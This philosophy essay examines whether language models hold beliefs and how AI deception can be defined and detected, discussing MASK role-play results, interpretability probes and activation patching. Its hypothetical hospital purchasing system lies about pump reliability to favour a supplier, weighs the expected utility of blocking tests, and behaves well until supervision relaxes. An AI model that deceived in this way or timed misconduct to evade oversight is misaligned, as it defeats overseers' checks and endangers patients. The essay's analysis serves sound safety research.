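Interpretationists have a fairly direct argument that an AI can have beliefs and desires. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, quoted in Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. This is Dennett's test applied to machines. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) gives the example of a language agent, a program that uses a language model to decide what to do in a simulated world. The agent has many conversations over a day, and a Valentine's Day party gradually takes shape. There is little to connect these conversations unless the agent wanted to hold a party.

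Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from the observation that ChatGPT correctly answers questions about the capital of France and much else. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows about that topic, and that whatever knows things also believes them. Answering is also an action, and actions come with intentions and goals, so they conclude that ChatGPT has a mind much like ours. They offer each step as good evidence, not as an account of what belief is. Similarly, if we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we reasonably conclude that Jones is the murderer, even though an innocent person could stand there too. They therefore don't see Block's machine as a problem for their argument, and they allow that some creatures may have knowledge that nobody could discover without brain scans.

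This makes them less vulnerable than strict interpretationists to cases of hidden belief. But their argument starts from correct answers, and a deceiver answers incorrectly about whatever it is hiding. Its honest answers on other subjects may show that it has beliefs without showing what it believes about the subject it is lying about.

Some people think language models only pass on human writing, as a library or photocopier does. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) partly defend this view but find it hard to reconcile with cases where a model seems to refer to something in a new way.

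### Predicting choices from reports

Smolin and Wilder tested how well beliefs predict what language models do. They gave nine models problems in which something unknown was either true or false. In one set, the models read patients' records and judged whether to test them for chronic kidney disease. In another, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a party game whose players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. In the third, they judged which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each set had 500 cases, and a model answered 16 separate questions about each case. Three were about how likely something was, and thirteen required a decision, such as whether to vote a player out.

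If a model has a degree of belief about a case, one number should account for all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder called this number z and let it range from 0 to 1. They assumed that the probability P of deciding to act depends on z as follows:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(z / (1 − z)), with b greater than 0.

The values of a and b are fixed for each question, and only z changes from case to case. Because b is positive, a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. After fitting a and b, the researchers worked out z in new cases from a model's answers about likelihood and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also used the model's decisions to predict its answers about likelihood.

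For the most capable models, the predictions ranked between 80 and 95 percent of cases correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Asking one of the best models for a probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive power of all its other answers combined. Weaker models did much worse, and the wording of a choice affected them more. A bet that wins two points if a player is the werewolf and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when the probability p that the player is the werewolf is above one third, because 2p is then greater than 1 − p. Weaker models often required a higher probability to take a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in another way. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

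An interpretationist can fairly count this as evidence that the strongest models have beliefs about such matters, though Smolin and Wilder claim only that talk of belief is useful for prediction. It tells us less about deception, because nobody gave the models a reason to lie. If a model reported a false probability but decided according to its real one, no single z would fit both, and the model would look confused. If it used the same false probability for both, z would fit very well but would measure the false probability. The Werewolf transcripts showed the models only the viewpoint of players who were not the werewolf. A model playing the werewolf, who has to mislead everyone else, would have been a harder test.

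### Role-play and unstable belief

One copy of a model may also believe what another copy doubts. Smolin and Wilder had two of their models write out reasoning about a case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers about the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. People also reach different conclusions on different days, but a person usually keeps a conclusion for a while, whereas a model starts a new conversation without the conclusion it reached in the last one.

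Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind describe a more serious difficulty in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). One scenario from MASK, a set of honesty tests, casts a model as a secret service agent who is guarding classified documents and is the only one who knows about a recent incident. The President then asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its word that they were, which MASK would count as a lie. But it also described its own stiff posture and the adrenaline in its veins, in the style of a novel. When the researchers asked Gemini who was most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini may have been playing a part, like an actor who tells a lie on stage without deceiving the audience.

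A prompt can also change what a model seems to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and it usually kept saying so even after they told it to stop role-playing. It did not persist like this when they had told it to pretend to be Qwen. After the MASK scenarios, too, it nearly always identified itself correctly once they told it to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues think that telling Gemini it was Qwen changed its belief about itself, so that its false statements were sincere. If they are right, researchers can't assume that a model still holds a belief it expressed in an earlier conversation.

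The example is unusual because a model has little evidence about which company made it apart from its instructions, so it may be reasonable for it to accept them. An instruction may not as easily make it believe that Paris is in Spain. Smith and colleagues suspect that a model believes a prompt more when the prompt is more plausible, which would also be true of people.

Chisholm's problem is also harder to solve for language models than for animals. We can work out what a dog believes from what it does because we have a fair idea of what dogs want. We know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. And a model that only converses gives us no actions to compare with its words. Smith and colleagues point out that if it says one thing today and the opposite tomorrow, it is not obvious which statement expresses its belief. An agent that can send email and run programs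 gives us better evidence, because someone may catch it doing what it denies.

It may even be unclear whose belief we are looking for. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* treats a language model as simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the AI system behaves. The Assistant might then sincerely deny a claim while the network simulating it carries the information that the claim is true, just as an author can know who committed a murder when the narrator doesn't. The denial would be false, but neither the Assistant nor the network would have to be lying.

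### Definitions of AI deception

Some philosophers define AI deception without mentioning what the system believes. Thormann discusses two such definitions in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*. Christian Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move its audience away from what they would believe with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Leonard Dung calls a system capable of deception if it can cause false beliefs because those beliefs help it reach its goals. A system has a goal in Dung's sense as long as ascribing that goal to it is useful for explaining or predicting its behavior.

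Thormann objects that these definitions don't separate deception from error. Suppose a language model has learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji, though there isn't one. When a user asks, the model says the emoji exists and links to a forum post. The user forms a false belief, which may well help the model get good ratings. This meets both definitions of deception, although the model has only passed on its own mistake. Thormann acknowledges that neither Tarsney nor Dung was trying to define the more sophisticated deception he calls strategic.

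His own definition uses simplified versions of belief and desire, which he calls g-beliefs and g-desires. A g-belief that p and a g-desire that q are states whose function is to cause, together, behavior that tends to bring about q if p is true. The system must also be able to combine them differently, so that the same g-belief leads to different behavior when the g-desire changes. A table has neither, while a thermostat has a few, all about temperature. A system strategically deceives someone about p if and only if:

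1. Its behavior causes them to g-believe p, which is false, or stops them from g-believing the truth.
2. The system g-believes that p is false.
3. It behaves this way because it g-desires that they g-believe p, and g-believes that this behavior will make them do so.

The definition rightly excludes the seahorse mistake. It also excludes an opossum that plays dead by reflex, and probably a model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. Smith and colleagues think such a model is most likely following a conditioned response and not trying to make Alice believe anything. If so, the model would behave deceptively without having a hidden belief, like Block's machine with its list of replies.

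Thormann also argues that we should look inside AI systems because skilled deception may look exactly like honesty. This is a good reason to distrust detection by behavior, but it is less clearly an objection to Tarsney's definition. A statement that leads people away from the truth is deceptive on that definition whether or not anyone can tell. The definition can't distinguish a skilled liar from someone who is sincerely wrong, so the objection about skill reduces to the one about error. Thormann's answer to that objection depends on treating g-beliefs as inner states. He notes that an interpretationist could instead ascribe them on the basis of behavior. A liar and a mistaken speaker who would behave alike in all circumstances would then have the same g-beliefs, and Thormann's answer would no longer distinguish them.

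### A goal has to show somewhere

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to buy infusion pumps, and the system's secret goal is to win contracts for a supplier, Norvik. The system has worked out that Norvik's pumps fail more often than a rival's, but it tells the hospital that Norvik's are the most reliable. By Thormann's definition, this is strategic deception. Because the system hides its belief about the pumps, it might seem to be a real X-worlder.

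Ordering Norvik's pumps doesn't reveal the deception, because a system that sincerely thought they were the best would order them too. But suppose the hospital offers to test both makes. A sincere system would expect Norvik to win and have no reason to object. A deceptive system would expect Norvik to lose, so it would have to either allow the test and lose the contract or invent an excuse to prevent the test, which a sincere system wouldn't do.

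The system's choice depends on how much it would lose by being caught. Suppose the contract is worth 10 to it, exposure is worth −90 because it would lose all later contracts, and losing only this contract is worth 0. An excuse that exposes the system with probability q has an expected utility of (1 − q) × 10 + q × (−90), or 10 − 100q, which is positive when q is below 0.1. The system will therefore allow a test when interfering looks too dangerous and prevent one when interfering looks safe enough. It would be more cautious if it had more to lose, but as long as the loss is finite, some risks are small enough to take.

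An X-worlder has no such limit, because he wants concealment for its own sake. The purchasing system conceals its real belief about the pumps only because doing so helps Norvik, and the concealment would achieve nothing if the system never acted on that belief. The belief must therefore affect what the system is disposed to do, and an interpreter who knew all its dispositions could identify the belief. In this respect the system is more like Anna, who applauds the purges in public and curses the radio at home.

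The argument assumes that the system could come to think the risk was small. A system that believed every apparent opportunity was a trap would never act, like the version of Viktor who sees police traps everywhere. This worry is plausible for systems that can recognize a safety researcher's prompts, though a system would have to be suspicious in every possible situation to match Viktor.

### Waiting for an occasion

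A less extreme system may run out of time. Suppose the hospital watches its purchasing so closely that the system never judges it safe to interfere. The system recommends whichever pumps do best in the tests, wins the hospital's trust and waits for the supervision to relax. After a year, the hospital replaces it. Everything it did was consistent with wanting only good pumps, so an interpreter working from its record alone would get its goal wrong.

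This system resembles Boris, who would have condemned the purges if he had reached Paris, but never did. Its clean record is weak evidence of honesty, as it would be for a human deceiver who hardly ever slips, because a deceiver that waits for safe occasions has little reason to slip. Like Boris, it is a counterexample only to theories based on past behavior, since its dispositions still differ from those of an honest system.

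Those dispositions are also easier to investigate than a person's. Nobody could take Boris to Paris, hear what he said there, and return him to Moscow with no memory of the trip. Researchers can do something close to this with an AI system by copying it and giving the copy a prompt that describes relaxed supervision. Smith and colleagues recommend changing a model's circumstances in this way to find out whether it deceives strategically or by reflex.

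However, the prompt may also change other things. The copy may believe it, or may read it as an invitation to play a dishonest buyer. An honest system that played the part would look like a deceiver. But researchers can try many versions of the prompt on fresh copies, and an honest system is unlikely to read all of them as fiction.

### States that never reach the output

A Weather Watcher can't deceive anyone, because deceiving someone requires acting. Language models produce text, and agents do much more. So no deceptive AI system is a Weather Watcher.

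A single state inside a network may come closer. The middle layers of a network can carry information that the later layers never use, so it has no effect on what the system writes or does. Because such a state doesn't affect the network's other states either, it is more like the locust's idle nerve code than like Wendy's expectation of rain, which affects her other thoughts but not her behavior. To resemble Wendy's beliefs, a group of states would have to affect one another without ever affecting the output. Training rewards a network for its outputs, so it is hard to see why such a group would develop, except by accident or as a remnant of something once useful.

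Thormann's definition would not count even Wendy's expectation as a g-belief, because a g-belief must have the function of causing behavior. That requirement is harmless in a definition of deception, since a deceiver has to act, but using it to define belief would beg the question against Strawson.

Engineers could also keep a network running but discard all its output. The network would then affect no one, but it would be more like a paralyzed patient than a Weather Watcher. Reconnecting its output would restore the use of an ability it already had, whereas Wendy would need a new one.

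### Decoding something that is not a brain

Putnam's argument about V-waves relied on the X-worlders having brains like ours. A language model's network is not a brain, so researchers can't apply a code that works on people to it. But they can learn the network's code from what the model says on subjects it has no reason to lie about, as Putnam's scientists could from the X-worlders' honest talk about politics.

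For this to work, the network must represent truth in much the same way whatever the subject. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reviews the evidence. One early probe learned to tell true affirmative statements from false ones but failed on sentences containing "not," which were absent from its training. Later researchers found a more general pattern in larger models. Others concluded that there were two patterns, one that tracked truth in general and one that depended on whether a sentence was affirmative or negative. The assumption therefore looks roughly right for large models.

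The results also depend on which concepts the investigators look for. Friedman and Duede mention a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, where researchers got very different results when they described its inner states in terms of "my" and "your" instead of black and white. Cappelen and Dever question such labels more generally. If the image that most strongly activates some part of a network looks to researchers like a dog's snout, they have supplied that label, and something about the network itself has to make it correct. Similarly, if a pattern shaped like Argentina lit up in your brain whenever you thought about Aristotle, that wouldn't mean you were thinking about Argentina.

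Researchers can address part of this doubt by testing what an internal state does. In a 2024 experiment that Thormann describes, Yang, Sun and Buzsáki told models either to answer honestly or to lie, and compared their internal activity. When they replaced the activity from the last layers of a lying model with the corresponding activity from an honest one, the lying model gave honest answers. This is like blocking the process that keeps an X-worlder's face still and hearing him scream. But the models were lying on instruction, so the activity might reflect obedience more than any wish to mislead. Thormann proposes looking instead for a state that represents the listener acquiring a false belief, and testing whether a model can still deceive when researchers interfere with that state.

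### Whether inner states need behavior

Friedman and Duede doubt that such tools are enough to identify a belief. They distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A defense lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and plan the trial on that basis, without believing it. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one situation to another, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. If a probe found "the client is innocent" in her head during the trial, we still wouldn't know whether she believed it or only accepted it. We would have to see what she does when the stakes change, for instance whether she would leave her children with the client.

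The distinction between belief and acceptance matters for deception because a deceiver may accept its own cover story while it talks to an auditor. If a probe finds the statement "Norvik's pumps are the most reliable" in the purchasing system during an audit, the system may believe the statement or may only be accepting it for the moment.

Friedman and Duede compare their view to a criticism of neuroscience. Researchers had studied how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals spread across the whole body. They then watched the fish hunt and learned that signals from prey reach a much smaller area of the body. When they applied signals like these, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede think that behavior across varied situations should similarly guide the study of language models. They don't say that looking inside a model is useless,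 or that it could never identify a belief.

The electric fish show how behavior helps investigators decide what to look for, but they don't show that every inner state must make a visible difference. Friedman and Duede's test for belief requires investigators to vary the evidence and the stakes, but doesn't obviously require the outputs to vary. Researchers could move the purchasing system from an audit to an unsupervised order and watch its internal activity in both situations. If the favorable view of Norvik disappeared as soon as the audit ended, they would have a reason to call it acceptance, even if the system wrote the same sentence each time.

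Behavioral evidence also has a weakness, which Friedman and Duede acknowledge: some systems act differently once they detect an observer. They recommend severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. A long record of good conduct under supervision is not a severe test of honesty, because a careful deceiver would pass it too. Internal evidence could make the test more severe. Friedman and Duede quote a remark from Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, that behavioral evidence is more limited for language models than for people, but that "we have perfect internal access" to them. However, we can have access to every number in a model without knowing what the numbers mean, so it seems best to use each kind of evidence to check the other.

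### Two systems with the same outputs

Ordinary deceptive systems pose little problem for interpretationists, since the systems' goals show in what they would do. A critic needs a machine version of Viktor and his sincere counterpart, two systems that would give the same output to every input but differ in belief. Suppose one purchasing system has learned from faulty records that Norvik's pumps are the best. Engineers build a second that keeps an accurate count of the pumps' failures, uses it to predict which questions will be awkward, and answers them all exactly as the first would. The second seems to know that the pumps are bad. But if belief depends only on behavior, the two systems must believe the same thing.

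In one way this pair makes a better objection than Viktor does, because engineers designed both networks and can inspect their every calculation. A behaviorist can say that nobody could have Viktor's infinite wish to seem loyal, or that his secret thoughts are a philosopher's invention, but it is much harder to say this about the networks.

A defender of the behavior-only view can reply by asking why we should treat the accurate count as the second system's belief. Everything the system does fits the view that Norvik's pumps are the best. It never protects a patient from a bad pump or does anything for Norvik that the sincere system would not do. The count affects only how it arrives at the same answers as the sincere system. A sincere system might also keep track of what critics say about the pumps in order to answer them, without believing them. Viktor lies awake over his neighbors, which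 is why we are sure he thinks they were innocent. We have no comparable evidence that the second system takes its count to be true.

Interpretationists who take a system's inner workings into account have an easier reply. Thormann borrows the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between behavioral interpretationism and computational interpretationism, on which an interpretation must also fit the system's internal states and mechanisms. On the computational view, as on Lewis's theory, the two systems can have different beliefs, because the best interpretation must explain how each one reaches its answers. The pair is then no counterexample, but belief no longer depends on behavior alone.

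The strength of the behavior-only reply depends on how else the second system uses the accurate count. If the system uses it only to help select answers, there may be no fact about whether the system believes it. But suppose the system also revises the count when new failures come in, uses it to estimate how many patients will be harmed next year, and relies on that estimate in long calculations that never affect an order. Then the claim that the system believes the pumps are reliable is about as implausible as the claim that Viktor approves of the purges.
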